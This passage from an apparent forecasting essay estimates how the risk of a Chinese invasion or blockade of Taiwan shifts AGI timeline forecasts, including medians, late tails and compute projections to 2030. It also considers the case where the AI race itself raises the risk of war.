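In most rows, moving from the lowest rate to the highest multiplies the result by about four. The choice of AI forecast matters about as much. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. With a 10% annual risk of invasion, that forecast implied that an invasion would come first in about 26% of cases. With his updated forecast in November, the figure fell to 13% at the same risk of invasion.

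It could rise again just as fast. The AI Futures Project now infers a speed-up from METR's report on Anthropic. Three months before that report, the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of that speed-up at less than 4%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives two reasons to think the group has overreacted. First, METR measured progress in automating AI research, and getting from there to AI that beats experts at everything may depend on data from outside that field. Second, he suspects that Anthropic's researchers sped up partly because they had more compute for experiments. In a model he cites, doubling that compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

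If he is right, a chip shortage would hurt more, even for the earliest milestones. He points to an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute rather than go back from the newest AI models to GPT-5.2. By that measure, losing half the team's compute would be worse than losing the newest models.

### What constant rates get wrong

Under a constant rate, AGI is as likely to arrive next week as in any later week, provided it hasn't arrived before then. Real forecasts put almost no probability on next week and more near the median, which makes a modest difference. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly one year, an invasion at 10% a year would come first in just under 10% of cases, compared with 13% under a constant rate. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly eight years, the figure would be 55% instead of 54%.

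The yearly rate of war also changes over time, and forecasters disagree on whether it rises or falls. In July 2025, forecasters on casens's Metaculus question (2022) put the chance of an invasion at 5% before 2026, 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035, so the implied yearly rate falls from about 10% to about 3%. By late October, the forecast was 0.5% for the remaining ten weeks of the year and 12% before 2028, so the implied rate rises from under 3% to about 6%.

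The American view reported by The Straits Times, that the danger could grow after Taiwan's 2028 election, also supports a rising rate. Suppose the annual rate is 3% during 2027 and 12% afterwards (invented numbers). With a one-year median for AGI, war comes first in 9% of cases, compared with 13% at a steady 10% rate. With an eight-year median, war comes first in 55% of cases, almost the same as at the steady rate. A lower rate in 2027 therefore reduces the chance that war comes first mainly for people with short timelines.

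All the rates may also be too high. In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) argues that many observers overstate the likelihood of war and that talk of 2027 has caused needless panic. The markets also have the biases described in the previous section. Someone who agrees with Liu might use the table's 2% column. At that rate, an invasion or blockade matters little for AGI dates in the next few years, but it still comes before an AGI date eight years away about one time in five.

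### Medians and late tails

A war that comes before AGI may not delay it by much, so the change in the forecast also depends on the length of the delay. The results below assume a 10% annual chance of invasion and a five-year delay whenever the invasion comes first, which is close to the handful of years Ted Sanders estimated. Five years is too long for a war that starts a few weeks before AGI, when the necessary chips would already be installed, so the results are on the high side.

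| Median without war | Median with the risk of war | 90% date without war | 90% date with the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 2.5 years | 3.0 years | 8.3 years | 12.0 years |
| 8 years | 11.1 years | 26.6 years | 31.3 years |

The 90% date is when the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 90%. In the first row, the risk of invasion moves the median by less than a month but the 90% date by three years. An invasion comes before AGI in 13% of these futures. Because that is more than a tenth, futures with a war now make up most of the slowest tenth of the forecast. Even with an invasion rate of 5% a year, the 90% date moves from 3.3 years to 4.5.

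The same risk lowers a 50% chance of AGI within one year only to about 48%, but it lowers a 50% chance of AGI within eight years to 39%. If the Manifold odds were right, someone who made the eight-year forecast in early 2026 without accounting for the risk of war was making a substantial error.

The late tail matters most to people who need to know how long they might have to wait, such as an investor with debts to repay or a government deciding how long to run a safety program. The AI Futures Project told a reader that uncertainty in its forecast spreads over more years in the late tail, partly because it projects that growth in compute and human labor will slow over time. This gradual slowdown stretches the tail smoothly, whereas a war would add a separate group of futures in which growth nearly stops and then resumes from a lower level.

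### Compute projections to 2030

A projection of how many chips the world will have in 2030 is exposed to the risk of an invasion in every year until then, even if someone builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance of an invasion between December 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 33%. If it is 5% a year, the chance is about 18%.

A blockade would matter as much for exports as an invasion. Metaculus lists a 40% chance of a blockade before 2030, or about 12% a year, beside casens's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2022). At that rate, the chance of a blockade between December 2026 and the end of 2030 is also about 40%.

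An invasion late in 2030 would hardly affect that year's total, so it is fairer to count only invasions that begin before 2030. At 10% a year, the chance of such an invasion is about 26%. If every such invasion left the world with less compute than any peaceful future, the median of a forecast that includes invasions would be at about the 32nd percentile of a forecast that assumes peace. This risk is large enough to change the central number as well as the tail in projections like Epoch AI's count of large models in 2030 or Europe 2031's estimate of data center power.

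The people who rely on the 2030 projections, such as regulators and power companies, are mostly planning for a world in which AI has not found ways to make chips faster and governments have not agreed to the pause that Lifland and colleagues urge. Someone who is confident of superintelligence in 2027 might reply that the projections will be obsolete by then, since either could happen.

### When the AI race raises the risk of war

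All of these calculations treat war and AI progress as independent, which the post's author doesn't fully believe. The author expects the two timelines to overlap, so AI could change China's decision about when to invade, and an invasion for other reasons could change AI timelines. The earlier post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* also describes a possible convergence of the two as worth discussing.

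If the race makes war more likely, a short timeline protects against war much less than the first table suggests. As an invented example, suppose the chance of war is normally 5% a year but rises to 25% in the last year before AGI, when China can see that it is about to lose the race.

| AGI arrives in exactly | War first, no link to AI | War first, higher risk in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 33% | 45% |
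| 1 year | 5% | 22% |

Moving AGI from eight years away to one cuts the risk of war by a factor of almost seven without the link, but only by half with it, because the dangerous year occurs however early AGI arrives. A forecaster who used the ordinary rate and assumed independence would understate the chance of war in the second row by 17 percentage points, and so be too confident that AGI would arrive on time.

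Polymarket's 13% is an average over traders with many different views of AI, most of whom probably don't expect superhuman researchers in 2027. Someone who does expect them, and who accepts Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument that fear of an American lead could prompt an attack, should put the chance of war in 2027 higher than the market does. If they instead think a slow race is the dangerous one, as in Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, they should put it lower.

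Closing Taiwan's fabs that late would delay AI less than strikes on data centers would. A forecaster worried about an AI-driven conflict therefore also needs to estimate the risk of such strikes, which the odds of an invasion of Taiwan don't measure.

### Whether readers can adjust for war themselves

AI forecasters have good reasons to leave war out of their models. They know about compute, algorithms and research, and a forecast that assumes peace shows what follows from that knowledge. Published rates of war differ by a factor of five or more, so including one would make every date depend on a very uncertain number. It would also force forecasters to revise their AI forecast whenever Chinese politics changed. If they state that they assume peace, readers who disagree about Taiwan can use the same forecast and adjust it with the formula above, each choosing their own rate of war.

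But readers can adjust a forecast for the risk of war only if they know whether it already includes that risk. Lifland and colleagues present their November dates as all-things-considered forecasts, but the headline doesn't make clear whether those dates allow for a war.

The confusion changes the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 by one or two percentage points, but it could move the 90% date by three years. The post made the same complaint about the group's earlier all-things-considered forecasts, when the AI dates were further away and the confusion could have had a larger effect.

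Mowshowitz says that pacing by the labs or a government pause would lengthen the timelines. Both are decisions about AI, as is the deliberate slowdown that the AI Futures Project excludes from its headline forecast. These are natural exceptions for people who work to influence such decisions, but a reader could easily mistake them for a complete list of what could delay AI.

Not knowing much about China is a weaker reason to leave war out of an all-things-considered forecast than out of a model. A forecaster can use published odds, as McGuire did with those from Metaculus, and say how far to trust them. Some groups have made their own forecasts of both an invasion and superhuman AI. According to a Manifold trader, Sentinel gave a 43% chance of an attempted invasion by 2030, which is roughly 11% a year. Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If those dates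 are medians and its yearly chance of an invasion has stayed the same, the move cut the chance that an invasion comes before superhuman AI from roughly 40% to 20%.
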